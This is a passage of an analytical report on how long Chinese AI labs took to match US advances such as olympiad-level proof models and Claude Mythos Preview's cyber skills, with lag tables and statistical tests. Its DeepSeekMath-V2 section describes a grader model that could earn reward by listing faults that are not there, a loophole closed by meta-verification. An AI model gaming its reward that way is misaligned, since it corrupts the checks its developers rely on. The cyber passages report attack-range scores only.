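Google DeepMind had reached silver level a year earlier, with 28 points. People first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the system needed up to three days for some solutions. In 2025 both companies' models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit.

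OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. Three former medallists marked its proofs for the company. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, whose work the contest's coordinators had marked. The best model then available to the public, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 13 points on the same problems in a test by the academic project MathArena.

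Neither company disclosed much about its method. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while the model was answering, rather than techniques built for the contest. Google said its model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and had trained on proofs and multi-step solutions. Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general tips for olympiad problems. Rivals could learn from these statements that a language model could solve such problems without Lean, but not how to reward it for a sound proof.

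OpenAI said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. On 1 August Google opened a faster version of Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan, but that version reached only bronze level in Google's own tests. Google gave the full version to a small group of mathematicians. Both companies published their models' solutions, which gave rivals a few finished proofs to study but far too few to train on.

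Within days of the contest, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, could also solve five of the six problems if a program made it check and revise its proofs repeatedly. At first they gave the model hints on two of the problems. Their procedure was public four months before DeepSeek's result, so a follower did not have to rely on what OpenAI and Google had said.

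### ByteDance's Seed-Prover

ByteDance also took part in the 2025 contest. In three days its system, Seed-Prover, solved four problems and part of a fifth, scoring 30 points, a silver-level result. It completed the fifth with more search after the deadline. ByteDance published its paper on 31 July, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

Twelve days is too short to build such a system, so Seed-Prover is evidence of parallel work, not of a response to OpenAI. It also used a different approach, writing its proofs in Lean and correcting them when the computer rejected a step. *Seed-Prover* (2025) shows how active this field already was in China. ByteDance's system solved 331 of the 657 problems on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in formal language, up from the previous best of 86. The previous records on the paper's three other tests belonged to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and to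 Kimina-Prover, which Moonshot AI had helped develop.

If solving five problems counts as a match, regardless of time or format, the Chinese lag was less than two weeks. But Seed-Prover took far longer than the contest allowed, and its method works only on problems that someone has translated into formal language. It did not match the ability to write a convincing proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

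### How DeepSeek trained a grader and a prover

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025, with open weights and a paper. DeepSeek had trained R1 with a reward that checks the final answer. This reward is of little use for proofs, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and many problems have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) instead describes training one model to grade proofs, then using its grades to train another to write them.

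The grader, or *verifier*, reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps, or 0 for one with a serious error. Its training began with proofs that human experts had graded, for about 17,500 problems from public contest archives. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

verifier reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

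A verifier that gives full marks to a proof the expert scored 0.5 therefore gets a reward of 0.5. But this rule also rewards a verifier that gives a bad proof the right low score while listing faults that aren't there. DeepSeek closed this loophole with *meta-verification*, in which another grader checks whether the listed faults are real, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that grader's score.

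The *prover* writes a proof and also an assessment of its own work. Its reward combines the two:

prover reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover's self-assessment rates it worthless, and 0 if it rates it perfect. The prover therefore earns more by finding its own mistakes, and still more by correcting them before it answers.

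As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot. DeepSeek then ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the combined verdicts as training labels, so it no longer needed human graders in the last rounds.

The finished model solved five of the six IMO problems, the same number as the US models. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American university contest in which the best human score was 90. DeepSeek used a great deal of computation to get these results. The model started with 64 attempts at each problem and graded each attempt 64 times, for a total of 4,096 gradings before the first revision. It then revised the best attempts for up to 16 rounds.

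DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence than Google's in some respects. The contest's coordinators did not mark it, the search was not held to the four-and-a-half-hour limit, and the problems and solutions had been online for four months. But a broader test supports the view that DeepSeek matched Google. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind, DeepSeek's model scored 99.0% on the basic half, compared with 89.0% for Google's gold-medal model, and 61.9% on the advanced half, compared with 65.7%.

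DeepSeek released its model 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, almost exactly as long as it had taken to match o1 with R1. Anyone could download DeepSeek's model before OpenAI or Google had released its own gold-medal version to the public.

It is harder to tell how much of this speed came from the demonstration. DeepSeek had published its earlier prover in April 2025, before the contest, and that model wrote its proofs in Lean. DeepSeek may have switched to ordinary language because OpenAI and Google had just shown that it could work, but it could also have planned the switch earlier.

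### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it limited the model to a few major technology companies, which were to use it to secure their software, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic published a long system card with test results but did not explain how it had trained the model.

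Two government institutes and several companies have since tested models for the same skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could attack a well-protected company.

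Two versions of the model share its name, so any claim to have matched it depends on which version is meant. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version, used in some of the first tests, from a much stronger one that Project Glasswing's members received. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version, which the British institute tested in May, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

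Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines about 15 tests, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. The lead was in turning known flaws into working attacks. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at this and Project Glasswing had sharply increased spending on the search.

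OpenAI soon came close to matching Mythos Preview. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the British institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.5 largely before it knew of Mythos Preview, so this is another case of parallel work. GPT-5.5 matched only the early version of Mythos Preview, since Epoch AI found the later one much better at developing attacks.

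Anthropic ended the general restriction on models of this class after two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It also released a companion model with restricted access, Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Rivals could now collect Fable 5's outputs in most subjects, but the safeguards made it harder to collect the outputs they would need to copy its hacking skill.

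### Chinese models on the same cyber tests

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Two weeks later, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which security researchers judged GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. That would be a lag of 2.3 months, but Mythos Preview's advance was least clear in bug-finding. According to the startup AISLE, even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

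Government tests placed GLM-5.2 well behind Mythos Preview. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The British institute agreed for short tasks, but on simulated networks it found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Irregular, which developed the CyScenarioBench test of multi-stage attacks, reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 solved nothing on it. Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of its runs on the same test.

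The next table gives the results on The Last Ones and on Epoch AI's cyber index. A dash means that no figure is public.

| Model | Release or announcement | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, first test | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | 165 |
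| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 2 of 10 | 162 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | – | – | 160 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced 100 days after Mythos Preview, was the first Chinese model to complete The Last Ones. If one complete attack is the threshold, the lag is 3.3 months. But K3 averaged fewer steps than Mythos Preview had in its first test, and only one more than Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. UK AISI and CAISI reported that by then the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, and that four closed models already available to the public had completed the network.

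The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness in this field. That would make sense if Moonshot had learned much from the outputs of US models, because the public versions of those models have safeguards against this kind of work, and a lab can only distil skills that appear in the outputs.

GLM-5.3 is the strongest Chinese candidate so far for matching Mythos Preview. Zhipu announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Lambert (2026) argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crosses the capability threshold set by Mythos Preview. If so, the lag between the two announcements would be 4.2 months.

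The scores do not quite support Lambert's claim. In the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart give GLM-5.3 160 points on the cyber index, five fewer than Mythos Preview. The claim is more defensible for the early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.3 is also two points behind GPT-5.5. In Irregular's October test, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It never completed the other ten, so its average success rate was at most 23%. If these are the CyScenarioBench scenarios, that is also below Mythos Preview's 29.2%.

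The index therefore showed no Chinese match by 23 October 2026, so the case is still censored at that date, with a lag of at least six and a half months. Some of the index's scores come from only a few tests, and a five-point difference could shrink as more results come in. The index also covers the best open-weight models, so a closed Chinese model may be missing from it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), which covers the British institute's newest and hardest network, does not help settle the matter because it reports results only for OpenAI's models.

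| Matching threshold | First Chinese match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Proves five of the six 2025 IMO problems, in Lean and without a time limit | Seed-Prover, July 2025 | Under 1 month |
| Proves five of the six in ordinary language | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Equals Mythos Preview in some bug-finding tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 2.3 months |
| Completes The Last Ones at least once | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.3 months |
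| Comes within one point of Mythos Preview on the cyber index | None by 23 October 2026 | Over 6.5 months |

### Does the longer wait for a match to Mythos reflect secrecy?

A long lag behind Mythos Preview would be likely even if secrecy had no effect. Epoch AI's trend would reach the model's level in November 2026, seven months after its announcement. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the usual gap for open models at four to seven months. Adding the two gives a lag of 11 to 14 months, with a match between March and June 2027. scaling01's separate forecast for general capability also gave 11 months. The estimate is rough, and AISI warned that the past gap does not predict how soon open models will repeat a jump of this size. But the lag so far is six and a half months, well short of the estimated range.

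OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5 from April, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 had not passed either model on the cyber index by October. Evidently, access to a product with safeguards was not enough for a lab to match it quickly. GLM-5.3 came closer to GPT-5.5 and may pass it first, but GPT-5.5 also had the lower score of the two.

Inside knowledge of a US lab may be worth less than the lab's secrecy suggests. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the research group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that working at a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing public and semi-public information 2.5 months early. Buck thinks algorithms and architecture have historically been the least important part of that advantage. But the guess is about what a safety researcher would want to know, and an engineer trying to copy a model might value the same secrets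 more.

The subjects also differ. Olympiad mathematics has decades of public problems with published solutions, and Lean can check a formal proof with very little compute. Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check, but DeepSeek could start from contest archives and a limited amount of expert grading. These resources were available regardless of what OpenAI and Google disclosed, and they probably shortened the lag.

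Automatic checking alone cannot explain the difference, because hacking tests can also be checked automatically. A program can check whether an attack reached its target, and public collections contain hundreds of real software flaws. The greater obstacle is task length. One full attempt at The Last Ones uses up to 100 million tokens, which AISI estimated would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, 100,000 practice attempts would cost $4.6 million. R1-Zero's training run cost far less and produced more than five million answers. A lab can practise on shorter exercises, but GLM-5.2 did better on short tasks than on long attacks, which suggests that the skills do not fully carry over.

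The olympiad was also easier to match in full. Its score has a maximum, the problems never change, and DeepSeek could spend as much computation as it liked on them. A model that solves five problems counts as a match even if the original could solve much harder ones. The cyber index has no maximum score. By the looser test of completing one attack, Chinese labs took a month less to match Mythos Preview than DeepSeek took to match the olympiad result.

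## What the lags show when set side by side

In the cases with a dated match, Chinese labs took a median of 9 months to match advances whose method was public and 7.1 months to match those whose method was withheld. If secrecy worked, withheld methods would be expected to take longer to match, but the difference is small, and several reasonable changes to the dates or thresholds reverse it. There are too few cases to show an effect in either direction.

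### The combined table

In the table, an advance counts as *published* if its method was open or described, and as *withheld* if its method was sketched or unexplained. The threshold is measured performance wherever a suitable test exists. Each lag is counted from when the originator first showed the advance, except for the two AlphaFold systems, where it is counted from the paper because DeepMind had shown results months before it published the method.

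| Advance | Disclosure | Output access at the start | Start | First Chinese match | Threshold | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large mixture-of-experts Transformer (GShard) | Described | None | June 2020 | M6 | Very large model of the same type | 9 |
| GPT-3 | Described | By application | May 2020 | GLM-130B | Higher MMLU score | 26 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Open | Yes | July 2021 | HelixFold | About equal accuracy | 12 |
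| 128,000-token context | Open, through other labs' work | Yes | November 2023 | GLM-4-9B | Equal RULER score | 7 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Described | Limited website | May 2024 | HelixFold3 | Comparable on common molecules | 3.7 |
| GPT-4 | Unexplained | Yes | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | Within one ECI point | 14 |
| Million-token context (Gemini 1.5) | Unexplained | Limited preview | February 2024 | MiniMax-01 | Equal RULER score | 11 |
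| Sora | Sketched | None | February 2024 | Kling 1.5 | As good against Movie Gen | 7.1 |
| o1-preview | Sketched | Yes, reasoning hidden | September 2024 | R1 | Higher ECI score | 4.3 |
| o3 | Unexplained | None until April 2025 | December 2024 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Within one ECI point | 10.5 |
| Veo 3 | Sketched | Yes | May 2025 | Wan 2.6 | Level on Arena | 6.9 |
| Olympiad gold | Sketched | None | July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Five of six problems in prose | 4.3 |
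| IsoDDE | Unexplained | None | February 2026 | Partial match only | Equal accuracy | Over 4.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unexplained | Selected organisations | April 2026 | None by 23 October | Within one point on the cyber index | Over 6.5 |

Two advances are missing. Rivals had already drawn level with Movie Gen when Meta published its paper, and R1 came from a Chinese lab.

The 128,000-token window is hard to classify because OpenAI did not explain its version, but Meta and others had published methods that reached about that length. If it is counted as withheld, the median lag becomes 10.5 months for published advances and about seven months for withheld ones.

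The median lag does not rise steadily as disclosure decreases. It is 9.5 months for open methods, 9 for described ones, 5.6 for sketched ones and 11 for unexplained ones with a dated match. The two withheld groups, sketched and unexplained, therefore differ more from each other than withheld methods as a whole differ from published ones.

### How dates and thresholds change the order

The next table shows the medians for the 12 advances with a dated match, recalculated using the "stricter" and "looser" thresholds from each case's table. Where a case has no second threshold, its lag stays the same.

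| Choice | Published median | Withheld median | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main table | 9 | 7.1 | Published |
| Internal dates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 9 | 7.1 | Published |
| The same, with o1 dated from the Q* report | 9 | 10.5 | Withheld |
| Access dates | 9 | 6.7 | Published |
| Stricter thresholds | 12 | 11 | Published |
| Stricter thresholds, except for mixture-of-experts | 9 | 11 | Withheld |
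| Looser thresholds | 5 | 2.4 | Published |
| Mixture-of-experts dated from Mixtral to DeepSeek-V2 | 7 | 7.1 | About equal |

Using internal dates could affect the comparison most. It lengthens the GPT-4 lag to 21 months and the GPT-3 lag to 30, but neither group's median changes, because these lags were already the longest in their groups. Dating o1 from the Q* report reverses the order of the medians, but that date is too early for the ability that R1 matched.

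For the other advances, if labs wait about equally long before showing each one, adding that time to every lag leaves the order unchanged. But if they wait two months longer to show withheld advances than published ones, the gap disappears.

The lags for withheld techniques are shorter when measured from the date users got access instead of the date the work was first shown, because OpenAI showed Sora and o3 months before it released them. The Sora and olympiad lags become negative, meaning that Chinese labs matched the work before users had access to it, though the size of the olympiad lag is unknown.

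Stricter thresholds lengthen both medians. The published median rises mainly because the lag for mixture-of-experts goes from nine months to 43, and hardly any lab used the design for most of that time. If that lag is kept at nine months, the withheld median is two months longer than the published one.

One model can also give different lags depending on the comparison. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, but level in cybersecurity with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. At K3's launch, Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called it a "Mythos-level model", which, taken literally, would end the Mythos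 Preview lag after 3.3 months.

Even a composite index gives different results when its tests change. 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Artificial Analysis added software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions to its index in late October. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth place to 12th, although the model itself had not changed. It now scores 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Using their own selection of tests, Cloutier and colleagues found that the May 2025 version of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, about twice the lag on the ECI.

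### A permutation test by hand

If disclosure has no effect on the lag, the labels "published" and "withheld" are arbitrary, and every way of distributing them among the cases is equally likely. A *permutation test* calculates the share of these arrangements that show at least as strong a link between withholding and longer lags as the real one. This share is the one-sided p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 is significant.

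Small groups limit how low the test's p-value can go. Six cases can be divided into three published and three withheld in 20 ways, so even if every withheld lag is longer than every published one, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With four cases in each group the minimum is 1/70, and with five it is 1/252.

Without o3 and Veo 3, which continue the same lines of research as o1 and Sora, there are five dated withheld cases and five dated published ones. The published lags are 3.7, 7, 9, 12 and 26 months. Pairing each withheld lag with each published one gives 25 comparisons.

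| Withheld case | Lag (months) | Published lags it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.3 | 1 |
| Olympiad gold | 4.3 | 1 |
| Sora | 7.1 | 2 |
| Million-token context | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | | 11 of 25 |

Chance alone would give 12.5 on average. To get the p-value, one writes out the ways of choosing five places from a ranking of ten and counts the total for each. One arrangement gives a total of 0 and one gives 1. The numbers that give 2 to 10 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14, 16 and 18. That makes 87 arrangements below the actual total of 11, so

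p = (252 − 87) / 252 = 165 / 252 ≈ 0.65

About two-thirds of random arrangements of the lags would favour secrecy at least as much as the real one does. With o3 and Veo 3 put back in, 15 of 35 comparisons favour secrecy, and the p-value is 0.68. The figures don't show that publishing a method slows rivals down either, since the test in that direction gives a p-value of 0.42.

To check whether the choice of thresholds could be hiding a difference, we can bias the comparison toward a longer withheld lag by applying the looser thresholds to the published cases and the stricter ones to the withheld cases. The withheld lag is then longer in 18 of the 25 comparisons, counting ties as half. One in seven random arrangements gives a result at least that high, so the difference is still not statistically significant.

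The contrast between sketched and unexplained methods is stronger. All three unexplained advances with a dated match took longer to match (10.5, 11 and 14 months) than any of the four sketched ones (4.3, 4.3, 6.9 and 7.1 months). Seven cases can be split into groups of three and four in 35 ways, and only one puts the three longest lags together, so the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. This might mean that naming a method's main ingredients tells rivals most of what they need to match it.

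There are good reasons not to rely on that result. The pattern emerged only after the lags were tabulated, and anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that looks significant. Moving the olympiad result from "sketched" to "unexplained", which would be defensible, raises the p-value to 0.11. The three unexplained advances also needed unusually large amounts of compute.

### Why the cases are not independent

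The permutation test treats each row as independent evidence, but the rows share causes. Seven of the 14 advances came from OpenAI and five from Google. If OpenAI tends to announce its work earlier than other labs, that habit affects half the table. The same followers also appear repeatedly. DeepSeek supplied the match for GPT-4, o1-preview and the olympiad result, so one unusually good team accounts for three of the seven dated lags for withheld advances. Without DeepSeek, all three would probably be longer.

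Cases from the same period share conditions such as the supply of chips and the number of experienced engineers. The three oldest advances in the table, from 2020 and 2021, were all published, and the five that started after November 2024 were all withheld. In the Rethink Priorities study of late 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models would become more closed. Followers also became faster over the same years. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open models took to catch up fell by about half with each new era of language models, down to 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5.

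A fairer test would therefore swap the "published" and "withheld" labels only between advances from about the same time. Seven of the dated cases started in 2023 or 2024. The two published ones took 3.7 and seven months to match, and the five withheld ones took a median of 10.5 months. The withheld advance took longer in nine of the ten possible pairs of a withheld and a published case, the reverse of the result for the whole table. Only two of the 21 ways to assign the labels favour secrecy at least this strongly, which gives a p-value of about 0.1.

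This comparison is the table's best evidence that secrecy delays rivals, but it is weak. One of the two published cases is the 128,000-token window, whose classification is doubtful, and the other is a protein model that needed far less computation than GPT-4. Still, the comparison shows that the longer median for published methods may reflect little more than how slowly Chinese labs caught up in 2020 and 2021.

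### What a survival curve adds

The medians so far leave out Mythos Preview and IsoDDE, because nobody has fully matched them. Leaving out such censored cases makes withheld lags look too short, since the advances that are hardest to match are the likeliest to be missing. Counting them as matched today would be wrong too. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they use a *survival curve*. Here the curve shows the share of advances that are still unmatched after a given time:

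S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all match times up to t

At each time when a match occurs, dᵢ is the number of matches and nᵢ is the number of advances that were still unmatched and under observation just before. A censored case counts in nᵢ until its observation ends, then drops out without counting as a match. The calculation for the nine withheld advances is as follows.

| Months | Still under observation | Matches | Share unmatched afterwards |
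|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 = 78% |
| 6.9 | 5 | 1 | 78% × 4/5 = 62% |
| 7.1 | 4 | 1 | 62% × 3/4 = 47% |
| 10.5 | 3 | 1 | 31% |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 16% |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The number under observation drops from seven to five between the first two rows because observation ends at 4.7 months for IsoDDE and at 6.5 months for Mythos Preview. The curve falls below 50% at 7.1 months, so the median doesn't change.

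Adding the two AlphaFold waiting periods as censored cases raises the median lag for withheld techniques to 10.5 months, above the nine months for published ones. DeepMind published the methods after 7.5 months for AlphaFold 2 and just over six for AlphaFold 3, before any Chinese lab had matched them.

Whether to add them depends on the curve's assumption that a censored case is as likely to be matched later as those still under observation. The assumption is reasonable for Mythos Preview, which drops out only because the data end in October. It is less safe for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out, so it may have stopped withholding partly because rivals were getting close. If so, the curve treats a technique that rivals were about to match like any other withheld technique, and overstates the lag.

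A simpler model assumes that the chance of a match is the same every month. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a theoretical study of restricted releases, uses this assumption. An actor can get a substitute through several independent routes, such as its own research, theft, distillation or a competitor's release, and the monthly rates of these routes add up. If a published paper contributes a rate of 0.03 a month and everything else contributes 0.07, the expected wait is 1/0.10, or ten months, with the paper and 1/0.07, or 14.3 months, without it. Withholding the paper adds little delay if the other routes are fast.

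Under this model, the estimated rate is the number of matches divided by the total months of waiting. The rate is 7/69.3 for withheld advances, an average wait of 9.9 months, and 5/57.7 for published ones, an average of 11.5 months. The ratio of the withheld average to the published average is 0.86, with a 95% range from roughly 0.24 to 2.7. The 14 cases are so few that they are compatible with withheld methods taking about a quarter as long to match as published ones, or nearly three times as long.

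The constant-rate assumption also fits poorly at the start. It gives labs the same chance of matching an advance every month, without allowing for the time they need to build a match. It implies that about a quarter of withheld advances should have been matched within three months, but none was matched that quickly at the thresholds in the main table.

### Related studies

No published study seems to examine, across many AI advances, whether catch-up times vary with how much the originator disclosed. The closest work on disclosure is Cottier's *Publication decisions for large language models*, part of the project on GPT-3. It records what the developers of GPT-3-like models published and estimates some of the effects. Cottier concluded that publishing details of training and design significantly affected how the technology spread. But these judgements concern individual models from one short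 period, and Cottier did not compare lags between disclosure levels.

Two larger studies sort the evidence by something other than whether a technique was published. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) traces how the ability to find, confirm and repair software flaws spread from laboratories' internal systems to public models and then to open-weight ones. Software agents collected more than 50,000 sources, and two of the researchers checked the 128 dated steps in the history. Within months, open-weight models could find and confirm flaws with comparable independence. The study classifies systems by who could use them, so it bears more on access to a system's outputs than on disclosure of its method.

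The other, described in MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), covers 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. It separates the effects of computing power, progress shared across the field, and advantages particular to one company. Scale alone explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, while proprietary techniques mattered more for models further back. A company's advantage could come from secret methods, better data, or better management, and it doesn't measure how long other labs take to catch up.

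Outside AI, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) used citations from 1981 to 1999 to compare how fast knowledge in scientific papers and patents spread between large US companies. The most common delay before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for patents. Both are forms of disclosure, so the comparison offers little evidence about secrets. Much of the delay for papers also comes from slow journal publication, since the most common delay for citations within the same firm was about 1.8 years.

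### Mansfield's survey and the difference between knowing and matching

The standard evidence on industrial secrets is *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which uses data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They had detailed information on how a new product or process worked within about a year.

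These figures measure when rivals knew something, while a catch-up lag measures when they could do it, so the figures are not directly comparable with the AI lags, even though they look close. Imitation took further time for Mansfield's firms too, as Adams and colleagues point out in their review of this work. An earlier study by Mansfield and two co-authors found that imitation cost about two-thirds as much as the original innovation.

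In AI, a lab's lead can last longer than the secrecy of its method, or end sooner. Baidu could read how AlphaFold 3 worked months before it had a comparable system, while MiniMax matched Gemini's million-token performance although Google had not disclosed its method. A US lab could therefore lose its lead within months even if its method stayed secret for years.

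## What else could explain the differences

In the combined table, Chinese labs took an average of 8.3 months to match the seven withheld advances with a dated match and 11.5 months to match the five published ones. The measured difference is therefore −3.2 months, which has the wrong sign if secrecy works. But that figure has two parts:

measured difference = effect of withholding + bias from other factors

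If something other than secrecy lengthened the withheld lags or shortened the published ones, the bias is positive and secrecy looks more effective than it is. The opposite changes make the bias negative, so secrecy looks less effective than it is. If withholding really delays rivals, the bias must be below −3.2 months.

### Compute

A lab with few chips takes longer to match an advance that needs a very large training run, whether or not it knows the method. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5's million-token window and o3 all needed a great deal of compute, and their developers explained none of them. A shortage of compute therefore lengthens several of the lags for withheld techniques and makes secrecy look more effective than it is.

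The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, a law and policy journal. The gap between individual companies can be wider. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But national figures overstate how far behind the largest Chinese companies are in compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of stricter export controls, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted US chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

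Epoch AI considered three ways a lab with a tenth of a frontier lab's compute might use its chips more efficiently, and asked whether they could make up for the shortfall.

Epoch AI saw no reason to expect poorer labs to invent algorithms faster than richer ones. A poorer lab could still invent better algorithms than its rivals, but testing them also takes compute, and most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments.

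A lagging lab could also copy the leaders' innovations. R1 is an encouraging example, since it took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a very speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. But even a lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leaders would move further ahead in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so knowledge from other labs has evidently not replaced those experiments. Copying also works in both directions, because US labs read Chinese papers.

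The last option is to train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI thought this was the most promising of the three, but doubted that the three together would close a tenfold gap.

The spending on experiments also suggests that compute and secrecy interact. A lab that has to rediscover a method uses chip time on failed attempts, and a lab with few chips can run fewer attempts at once. Withholding a method may therefore delay Chinese labs more than it would delay a US rival with plenty of chips. In that case, some of the delay that seems to come from a shortage of compute is a result of secrecy.

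Chinese labs matched GPT-4, the full o1 and o3 two to four months later than US companies that also lacked the originator's method. This gap is the best indication of how much delay came from factors other than withholding, and compute could account for all of it. Compute cannot account for much in the olympiad or AlphaFold 3 cases, where the training runs were small by comparison or the Chinese labs had no extra delay.

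### The regression on 809 models

The MIT study of 809 language models seems at first to settle the matter in favour of compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

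Here y is the model's score, corrected for random guessing. The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 for a score of 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. The period term is the same for every model from the same part of the sample, so it captures progress that the whole field shared. The company term, which the study calls "secret sauce", is the same for every model from one developer. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

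With ten times the compute, a model that scored 50% would gain 0.79 in log-odds and score about 69%. The same coefficient turns a company's advantage into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(company effect / 0.79)

DeepSeek's company effect of 0.28 is equivalent to using 2.3 times as much compute as a small developer, and Microsoft's effect of 1.41 is equivalent to using about 60 times as much.

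The figure of 80% to 90% comes from breaking down the scores of the best models. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, extra compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress added 0.7 and company effects added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was also less efficient than OpenAI's models usually are, which subtracted 1.3.

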